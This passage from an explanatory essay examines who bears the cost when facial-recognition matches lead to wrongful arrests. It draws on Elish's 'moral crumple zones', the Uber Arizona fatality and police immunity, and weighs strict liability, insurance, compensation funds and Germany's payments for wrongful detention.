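The loss is smaller for people like Killinger than it first appears, because the preamble to the proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human assessed it before acting. The Commission reasoned that the harm in such cases is easy to trace to the human. This exclusion would have covered most arrests after a face search, where it is difficult to find out why the software gave a wrong match, even though the officer is easy to identify.

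A person wrongly detained in the EU therefore relies mostly on national law, which differs between the 27 member states and often requires proof that an official was at fault. EU data-protection law also entitles people to compensation, including for distress, if an agency processed their data unlawfully, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires compensation for unlawful detention. But an arrest based on reasonable suspicion can be lawful even if the suspect turns out to be innocent. If the software also met every legal requirement, the suspect may have nobody to sue.

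### The person nearest the machine

Lawsuits name individuals, and the public tends to direct its anger at them too. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in many automated systems the nearest human absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

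One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel indicated that the system had sent a valve the command to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open. The operators received much of the blame.

A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings, and it had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors didn't charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, but she had no part in designing the software.

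This is the opposite of the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. The two can occur together, because an organisation that can't find anyone who deserves the blame may blame whoever is available.

Jager fits Elish's description only partly. He accepted full responsibility for an error that others had contributed to, since the casino had chosen the software and Killinger's lawyer says the city had failed to train its officers. But although he told Killinger that "our hands are tied", he could have taken the fingerprints before treating the match as settled. An airport officer with ten seconds per passenger fits the description much better.

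American police cases also show that the person closest to the system's decision doesn't always bear much of the consequences. Jager has immunity for the arrest. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) states that the main investigator became a corporal in December 2024, four months after Dillon's arrest. If the officer is protected and the city isn't liable, the innocent person bears the loss.

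The law could instead match each person's duties to the control they had. In Gless and Whalen-Bridge's *Human–Robot Interaction in Law and Its Narratives*, a 2024 collection, Janneke de Snaijer considers limiting surgeons' duty of care under Swiss criminal law when they work with robots. An equivalent rule for police would excuse an officer for failing to detect a flaw in the network, but not for ignoring a driving licence. That treats officers fairly, but it doesn't compensate the person they arrested.

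### Strict liability, insurance and funds

Under strict liability, an agency would pay for every mistaken detention, whether or not anyone was careless. The main argument for this rule is that it gives agencies an incentive to prevent mistakes. Suppose a city makes 200 arrests a year after face matches, and four are mistaken, each causing $50,000 of harm. An independent check before each arrest would cost $300, or $60,000 a year, and prevent three of the four mistakes. The checks would avoid $150,000 of harm a year, so the city ought to make them.

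Now let immunity and the difficulty of proving a bad policy defeat nine claims in ten. The city expects to pay $20,000 a year without the check and $5,000 with it, so spending $60,000 on checks looks wasteful. Under strict liability it would save $150,000 by spending the same $60,000. (The figures are invented, and a city also has other reasons to avoid arresting innocent people.)

Police might respond by making fewer arrests, including correct ones, because they would pay for their mistakes but earn nothing for preventing crimes. But voters reward public safety, which reduces this problem. A harder problem is that an agency that pays whenever it admits a mistake has a reason not to admit any. Prosecutors might keep a weak charge alive, or offer to drop it if the suspect gives up his claim. An independent body should therefore decide whether the detention was mistaken.

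Insurance spreads the cost, which matters to a small town that one large award could ruin. It can also improve conduct. John Rappaport found in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) that insurers press police departments to adopt better policies and training, and may raise premiums or refuse cover for departments that don't. An insurer could require corroboration before every arrest based on a face match. But insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so it does nothing for Killinger if both Jager and Reno win. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

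A compensation fund can pay victims without anyone having to identify who was at fault. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents. Police face searches are fairly similar, since the public benefits from them and a few people are seriously harmed. A charge of 50 cents on each of a million face searches would raise $500,000, enough for ten payments of $50,000. But a flat charge would make careful police forces subsidise careless ones, so the charge should rise with a force's record of mistakes. This would restore much of the incentive that strict liability provides.

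The best remedy for mistaken detention is probably a fixed payment from the agency that held the person, who could still bring an ordinary claim for greater losses. The agency could then recover a share from a vendor whose software was defective, and lawmakers could forbid contracts that cap this share at a token amount. The payment should also cover mistaken detentions that involve no software, such as when an officer misremembers a face, because they are no less harmful to the person detained.

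Germany already has a scheme of this kind for people whom prosecutors wrongly held. It doesn't require proof that an official was at fault. It covers financial losses and pays a daily sum for the loss of liberty, and Germany raised that sum to €75 in 2020. The daily sum applies only to detention that a court ordered, so a man whom police released after half a day wouldn't get it.
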